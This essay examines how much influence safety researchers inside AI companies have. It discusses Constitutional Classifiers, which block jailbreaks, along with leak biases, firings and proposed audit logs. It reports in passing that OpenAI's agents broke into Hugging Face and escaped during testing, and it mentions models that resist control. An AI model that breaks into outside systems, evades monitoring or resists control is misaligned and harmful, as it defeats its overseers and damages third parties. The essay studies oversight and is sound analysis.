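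OpenAI's new guidelines for training runs could bring it somewhat closer to a bank with strong risk management. A head of safety who can refuse an expensive run and still expect to keep the job has authority that most people in the interview studies lacked.

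## Is insider influence mostly gradual, cultural and hidden from outsiders?

Most of the evidence so far comes from open disagreements, in which someone asked for a safety measure and someone more powerful decided whether to adopt it. Defenders of insiders reply that safety researchers mostly change a company slowly, by building tools and influencing their colleagues' opinions, so an outsider who counts refused requests will miss nearly all of their effect.

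This could be true, but it is also a convenient belief about influence nobody can see. Testing it requires knowing how the influence is supposed to work.

### Influence without winning a fight

Insiders could plausibly influence a company in four ways. They can make a burdensome safety measure easier to adopt, build tools that colleagues come to use routinely, change what colleagues and leaders believe, and deter leaders from proposing things their staff would resist.

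Making a safety measure cheaper helps when leaders won't increase the safety budget. In the earlier example, a company with a budget of 10 couldn't afford the longer testing. If insiders halved the cost of that testing, the company would adopt it, even though its leaders cared no more about safety than before.

Once a safety tool becomes routine, insiders don't have to argue for it each time. David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public in October 2026, says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied its major launches (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Once a company publishes such a report with every major launch, anyone who wants to skip one has to explain why. Routine tests can also produce the evidence for a costly decision later, as OpenAI's internal tests did for GPT-6.1 Astra.

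A reader commenting on Remmelt Ellen's post *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argued that the beliefs of people in an organisation tend to converge, so the organisation will take the danger of AI more seriously if some of them argue persuasively that it could kill everyone. He added that colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's worries more easily than those of an engineer who builds the models.

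The term "pacing" may have spread in this way. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, credits Jasmine Wang with coining it. A staff letter then popularised it, and Amodei used it in the title of his September essay. This is weak evidence of influence, since people can adopt a word without the belief behind it.

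Insider influence leaves the least evidence when it works by deterrence. Suppose a company's leaders consider ten risky plans, quietly drop four because they expect resignations, and go ahead with the other six over their staff's objections. The record then shows that insiders lost all six arguments, although they prevented four of the ten plans, because arguments took place only over the plans leaders thought were worth one.

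These mechanisms don't all contradict the critics. If insiders succeed by making safety measures cheap, cost still decides what the company adopts, as the graded version says. Deterrence is a bigger problem for the strict version, because leaders give up something they wanted. Tools and beliefs would count against the critics if they ever led a company to make a sacrifice it would otherwise have refused.

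### How Anthropic made a safeguard cheap

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented example of researchers reducing the cost of a safety measure. The classifiers are AI models that check users' requests and the main model's answers, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Researchers train them on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed. They are meant to stop people from using jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, to get help with weapons such as nerve agents.

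Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first prototype of its classifiers for blocking jailbreaks withstood thousands of hours of attacks, but needed a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. In automated tests, a model with an improved version refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. The improved version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic.

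Sharma and colleagues thought these costs were low enough for practical use. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the same costs had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. Both papers come from Anthropic, and several people worked on both.

For the new version, the researchers built a classifier that reads each answer together with the question, because attackers had learned to disguise dangerous answers, for example by having the model call chemicals "food flavorings". This made the system harder to fool but 50% more expensive to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front, so that only about 10% of traffic reached the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity. The main model produces this activity anyway, so the probe adds almost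 nothing to the running cost, and it passes only about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

| System | Compute overhead, with the earlier design as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attacks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier in front | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
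| Probe in front | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a final overhead of roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.0. The fall from 23.7% to 1% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because a classifier adds a smaller percentage to the compute a larger model uses, but the table, which uses one baseline, shows a larger fall of 96.5%. Newer underlying models and faster software account for some of that fall. Refusals also fell for other reasons, since the earlier design's refusal rate was already down to 0.073% when Cunningham and colleagues tested it.

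If a company will give up at most 5% of the compute it uses to serve customers, the 2025 version takes too much and the 2026 version falls well within the limit. An outsider who saw only the final decision would correctly record that the company had adopted a measure that takes little compute, as the strict version of the claim predicts, but would miss a year of work by insiders. Leike, who left OpenAI complaining about compute, gave high-level guidance on the 2026 version at Anthropic.

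The example is limited evidence of adoption because the one-month trial in December 2025 was a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system runs on real traffic without affecting users. Anthropic had also introduced its third level of safeguards in May 2025, so it was willing to give something up for protection against weapons misuse before this version existed. Sharma and colleagues say they worked under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so a written commitment may have helped create demand for a more efficient safeguard.

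Insiders can't make every safety measure less burdensome this way. Better engineering can shrink a classifier's compute bill, and automated tests might shorten a review. But if the safest choice is to wait six months until someone understands a model better, the delay is itself the safety measure, and a two-week wait would be a different, weaker measure.

### How visibility distorts the record

A researcher whose request is refused may resign or talk to a journalist, while one who cuts a classifier's cost by 96% publishes a technical paper that few people read. Outsiders will therefore hear about more failures than successes, even if insiders do fairly well. But companies also advertise their sacrifices, which biases the record the other way.

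Suppose insiders at a company make 20 costly requests, and leaders refuse 14 and adopt 6. The table shows what outsiders would see on average in two imaginary cases.

| | What happened | Staff leak refusals | Company publicises adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that become public | 14 in total | 40%, or 5.6 | 10%, or 1.4 |
| Adoptions that become public | 6 in total | 5%, or 0.3 | 80%, or 4.8 |
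| Apparent share refused | 70% | 95% | 23% |
| Apparent share adopted | 30% | 5% | 77% |

The same company seems to refuse almost every request in the first case and looks very responsive in the second. The difference depends on how much more likely refusals are than adoptions to become public. In the first case refusals are eight times as likely to become public, which turns true odds of 14 refusals to 6 adoptions into apparent odds of 112 to 6. More disclosure doesn't help unless it changes this ratio. If both percentages in the first case doubled, outsiders would see twice as many decisions and still conclude that the company refused 95% of requests.

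The known cases are probably skewed in both directions, because sources leaked that the Superalignment team's requests were refused, while OpenAI and Anthropic announced most of the 2026 delays themselves. Counting these cases together can't give a reliable success rate.

A refusal is also more likely to become public if something goes wrong afterwards. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the newest models needed better monitoring during tests. Executives replied that testing had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The New York Times saw the messages but published them only after the break-in. If the agents had never escaped, the emails would probably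 still be private.

Even a public decision can be hard to classify. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release a model it called Model 2, which was noticeably better than its predecessor at many internal tasks. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, according to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An outsider who saw the decision as a sacrifice for safety might therefore be wrong.

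Two other biases make insiders look more successful than they are. One comes from non-disparagement terms, which forbid former employees from criticising a company. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign such terms, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice in May 2024 after journalists reported it, though confidentiality agreements can still stop people from describing internal decisions. If such terms halved the leak rate for refusals in the first case from 40% to 20%, the apparent share refused would fall from 95% to 90%.

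The other bias comes from requests that insiders never make. If they had wanted ten more costly measures but said nothing because they expected a refusal, the company would have adopted 6 of the 30 measures they wanted, or 20% rather than 30%. Leaks can't correct this bias, because the company never had to refuse those requests. Deterrence has a similar hidden effect in the insiders' favour, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

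### What insiders say about their own influence

The broadest recent testimony is in *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026), which draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Staff were discussing whether to keep future models internal, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

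An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed to its pretraining delay.

This supports part of the cultural account, since concern about safety seems to have spread well beyond a few specialists. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) had already described elite researchers as leading a rebellion at their companies. But colleagues who agree with insiders may not be able to change what leaders do. Mills's sources also said they feared future decisions, which is weaker evidence than a past refusal.

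*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, published in The Indian Express, cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with leaders even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. One source said that in August 2026 a senior executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve security infrastructure. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

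The break-in at Hugging Face was probably the main reason for the known reassignment, as with OpenAI's training pauses. The timing doesn't fit gradual influence very well, because steady persuasion should have produced noticeable improvements in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the reassignment came about a month after the break-in. A defender could still call this gradual influence, because the company eventually did roughly what its staff had wanted.

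Robinson's account is useful because he spent years on one of the routine tools that are supposed to give insiders influence. In an essay for The Atlantic, he praised his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices, but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants, where layers of backup stop one mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its monitoring and working more with outside testers.

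Robinson mainly objects to OpenAI's method of releasing models, finding problems and then improving its guardrails. He argues that this guarantees periodic failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. Safety reports can become routine within this method without changing it. An insider could then succeed at the work without making the company as careful as it should be.

The three fired researchers give a more favourable account, even though they had reason to be bitter. Korbak and colleagues write that, until the week of their dismissal, staff could disagree openly, raise safety concerns and draw on the expertise of independent organisations. They say this was part of what made OpenAI special, and that their former colleagues are now afraid.

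OpenAI fired three researchers who had been arguing inside the company about new model designs that could speed up progress but make systems harder to understand, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, three dismissals can damage a culture of open disagreement, which makes it a less secure form of influence than a rule or a veto.

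All these witnesses are unusual in some way. People who resign in protest are more dissatisfied than those who stay, and the ones who talk to reporters may be more dissatisfied still. Such departures were already in the news before the break-ins (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). Employees who stay and praise their company often hold its shares, and colleagues who thought they had no influence may have left. Even two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the staff at two large companies. Like the interview studies, their accounts can't show how often insiders win.

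### Would the influence hold in a real conflict?

Some critics accept nearly everything defenders say about culture. They agree that many employees are sincere, that leaders may be too, that safety research changes the products, and that companies spend a lot on safety in absolute terms. But they think a company will sacrifice safety whenever it seriously conflicts with the company's power or its ability to build better models. In their view, people then find reasons why the company's choice was responsible, and those who can't will leave or lose their jobs.

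On this view, most hidden influence is irrelevant. Ten years of helpful tools and friendly meetings would look the same in a company that would sacrifice a great deal for safety and in one that never would, so only a conflict could reveal the difference. The critics cite OpenAI's unkept compute pledge and Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy as conflicts in which safety lost.

One reply is that insiders can do a great deal without such a conflict, because companies mind delays much more than losing a little compute. Suppose a company needs 180 days to develop its next model. If only compute limits its speed, giving 5% of its chips to safety researchers would stretch this to about 189 days. In practice the delay should be shorter, since people and ideas also limit progress. A six-week safety review before launch would add 42 days. Safety researchers might therefore get a huge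 number of chips if they don't try to delay the launch.

This concedes a good part of the critics' claim, because insiders still lose when safety would slow the company down. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the danger a company can remove without delaying anything. If well-funded research and safeguards that cause little delay are enough, insiders can achieve most of what matters while losing nearly every argument about launch dates. But if some models will be too dangerous to build until people understand them better, losing those arguments could cancel out everything else insiders have done.

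Mills found insiders divided over controlling the most advanced models. Nobody had a technical solution, but some thought the problem was fixable while others wanted to stop training. Critics who dismiss the temporary sacrifices of 2026 as good publicity should say in advance what kind of sacrifice would change their minds.

### Does safety work make the race look respectable?

Ellen objects that safety researchers may do harm even when they have influence. He argues that a company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic people, lobby politicians and sell to customers. He calls this "safety-washing". He also thinks that techniques for inspecting and aligning models help companies turn them into better products.

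Constitutional Classifiers show why this is a reasonable worry. Sharma and colleagues aim to develop safeguards that "enable the wide deployment" of models with advanced scientific abilities. A cheap classifier makes each conversation safer, but it may also let a company sell a model it would otherwise have held back. The classifier is clearly good if the company would have released the model anyway, but if the company would have waited, it is less clear that the classifier reduces total risk, because it does nothing about dangers such as a model that resists control.

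80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, replied to Ellen that working at a leading AI company can be the best career step for some of its readers, even outside safety teams. The reader who argued that beliefs converge said instead that if a careful researcher turns down a job, the company will hire someone less skilled and less concerned about safety, and will still advertise its safety work almost as effectively.

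That argument is strong for one researcher, whom a company can replace, but weak for a whole profession, because a company could not easily replace several hundred researchers who left together and explained why. Ellen wants this kind of collective action. He thinks that if prominent organisations stopped recommending these jobs, people who care about AI safety would see that they might need to restrict the companies' work. But much of the research that makes models follow instructions has commercial value, so companies would keep doing it and could still call it safety research.

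When a company gains credibility by employing safety researchers, they also gain some power to damage it by leaving. Robinson's criticism carries more weight because he worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, and the same is true of Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But researchers have to be willing to use that power, and many who want to influence executives privately will avoid embarrassing them in public. The legitimacy they lend the company is part of what they give in exchange for being heard.

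Ellen's objection shows that adding up insiders' influence over individual safeguards is the wrong measure if the same people also help their company move faster, but it doesn't show that insider influence is small.

### What could outsiders check?

If hidden influence is real, it should leave traces inside the companies. The most direct check would be a log in which staff record every significant safety request, who made it, what they expected it to cost, and what leaders decided and why. Staff would have to record the expected cost before the decision.

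An outside evaluator could then draw a random sample of requests from the log. If leaders had adopted 15 of 50 costly requests, the true adoption rate would probably be between about 17% and 43%. That range is wide, but it would rule out both the 5% and the 77% that outsiders saw in the imaginary cases. The company would need to publish only the totals. If making measures cheap is as important as defenders think, the log should also show that some measures became cheaper after they were first refused and were later adopted.

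A log would miss requests that staff were afraid to make. To improve the figures, managers might also discourage staff from making formal requests. The evaluator should also privately ask randomly chosen employees which measures they had wanted but never proposed. To look for deterrence, the evaluator could compare early plans for a launch with the final ones and ask leaders why they dropped the riskier parts.

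The embedded evaluators could do some of this work. Hindustan Times reports that METR's access at Anthropic excludes subjects such as model designs. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share from a pilot there, which included researchers from Redwood Research. Neither restriction would necessarily stop an evaluator from counting refused requests.

Comparing companies is another possible check. If staff culture matters, companies with many influential safety researchers should respond differently to the same pressure. An Axios newsletter reports a wide gap in safety grades between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on one side and companies such as xAI and Meta on the other. xAI and Meta had not shown that they invested more than minimally in safety research. But, as with risk managers at banks, the gap may reflect what each company's leaders already wanted.

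Culture was also a poor predictor of what happened in August 2026. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out a critical level of danger, while Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious company, said it didn't need to pause if it followed its planned safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this "a bit of a script flip". This is only one comparison, and the difference might be due to the companies' different models or to OpenAI having just had the worse accident. It would be more informative to compare a single company before and after many of its safety researchers left for a competitor.

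A practice that is part of a company's culture should also continue after the people who introduced it leave. OpenAI may be a test of this. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* adds that senior staff on separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and that the heads of ethics and safety had recently left. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says that OpenAI disputes the report and maintains that the team still exists.

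Within weeks of the reported change, OpenAI slowed Astra under the framework this team had worked on. That suggests the practice outlasted the reorganisation, though the break-in at Hugging Face had given leaders another reason to follow the framework. A better test would compare the assessments of several later models with those of earlier models, including how long they took, how many people worked on them and whether the results ever changed a launch date.

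The firings at OpenAI allow a similar comparison. If open disagreement used to influence decisions there, and staff have become afraid to disagree, they should raise fewer objections, and leaders should change fewer plans in response. If objections become rarer but leaders change as many plans as before, the old culture of debate probably had less influence than its participants believed.
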